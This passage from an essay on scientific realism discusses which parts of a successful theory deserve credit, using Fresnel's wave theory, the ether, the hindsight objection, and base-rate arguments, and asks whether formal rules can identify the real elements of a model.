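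Anderson identified the positron as a light positive particle without using Dirac's equation. Modern detection often depends more on the theory being tested. Stemeroff notes that detectors at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, produce so much data that physicists must discard most of it immediately. They use the standard model to decide what to keep, and this is the same theory that the experiments test. The experiments can still test it, because its predictions can fail in the data that physicists keep.

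If researchers can intervene on an element, they can learn what it does without first agreeing on what it is. Gurnee and colleagues did this by swapping a language model's variables for "spider" and "ant". Loosening one spring can similarly show what its stiffness does. But nobody can intervene on the early universe, and an intervention on one mental ability might be hard to interpret.

### Credit for the parts that worked

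A successful prediction is evidence for an element of a model if the prediction depends on that element. Selective realists such as Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos apply this to whole theories. They hold that a theory's success justifies belief only in the parts that produced the success, not in what Kitcher calls the "idle parts". They give particular weight to novel predictions, which concern results nobody had yet observed.

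Fresnel's wave theory of light led to a famous prediction. After Fresnel submitted a paper on the theory to the French Academy of Sciences in 1818, Siméon Denis Poisson worked out that it implied a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a round disk. The spot then appeared in an experiment.

All points on the disk's edge are equally far from the centre of the shadow, so the waves from them arrive there in step. Suppose a distant lamp shines on a disk four millimetres wide, with a screen one metre behind it. At a sixteenth of a millimetre from the centre, the distances to the nearest and farthest points of the edge differ by 250 nanometres, which is half a wavelength of green light. The waves from those two points therefore cancel, and the light there is fainter.

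We can test which parts of the theory deserve credit for the prediction by leaving them out. Fresnel could not have predicted the spot without waves that reinforce and cancel one another, but his calculation doesn't use the stiffness of the ether or any other fact about its material. By this test, the waves correspond to something real, while the successful prediction gives us no reason to think that the solid ether does.

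Critics, including the philosopher Kyle Stanford, object that realists find this division easy because they already know which parts survived. For most of the nineteenth century, physicists didn't think they could keep the waves and give up the ether, since a wave seemed to need a material to travel in. Cordero quotes the physicist John Ambrose Fleming, who wrote in 1902 that the ether was "not merely a convenient scientific fiction", a few years before Albert Einstein treated it as optional.

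Psillos also argues that Fresnel's word "ether" referred to the electromagnetic field, so even the ether had a real counterpart. Larry Laudan had objected that an earlier version of this defence made it too easy for a word to refer to something. If "ether" means whatever causes the effects that led people to introduce the word, it can hardly fail to refer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that by this standard, Aristotle could have been referring to paths in curved spacetime when he wrote about how things naturally move.

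The objection from hindsight is serious but doesn't refute selective realism. A physicist in 1818 could have checked that the calculation of the bright spot never used the stiffness of the ether. But the check could not have shown whether waves are possible without a medium, because that depended on physics nobody had yet developed. So people can sometimes identify in advance what a calculation uses and still be wrong about which of its assumptions they can give up.

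Cordero tries to choose without hindsight which parts of a theory to accept. He would accept those that have had empirical success and that nobody has a specific reason to doubt, and he notes that many of them also gain support from outside the theory. He expects later theories to keep these parts, at least within a limited range, and says his view fails if they often don't. This makes the view testable, but he admits that selective realism still needs a "non-ad hoc criterion" for choosing the parts.

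We also have to consider how often false theories make successful predictions. Suppose there are 10 true theories and 1,000 false ones, and that all the true theories and 5 per cent of the false ones make a successful novel prediction. Then 60 theories succeed, but only 10 of them are true. P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender argue that nobody knows the real proportions, and recommend debating particular theories rather than science as a whole.

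### How strong the argument is

The example of the two balls proves that no rule using only the equation and the initial data can always give the right verdict, but nobody has a comparable proof against every wide rule. Two different targets can produce the same table of data, as Spearman's single ability and Thomson's many elements do, but a defender of a wide rule can ask for more data to tell them apart. Nobody knows whether such pairs would remain however much data we collected. Newman's objection counts strongly against rules that accept an element because something in the world has a matching structure. Belot's argument is a problem for rules based on symmetry, though it doesn't rule out a better definition of symmetry.

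The rest of the case against wide rules rests on the accumulation of examples. When such a rule gave the right answer, it usually relied on a restriction that somebody had chosen using knowledge of the target, such as when the throw began, what surrounded the planet, or the fact that only one spring had changed. This is evidence that the knowledge is necessary, but a clever enough procedure might do without it. If a program received only equations and unlabelled measurements, chose its own restrictions, and gave correct verdicts on a wide range of new cases, it would seriously weaken the argument. A program that used camera readings to find when a throw began would be a small step in that direction.

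A formal rule can also be useful without always being right. If the clock starts when the ball is released in nine out of ten textbook problems, a student who discards every negative root will usually get the right answer. But before using the rule on problems from elsewhere, the student would need to know when the clock starts in those problems.
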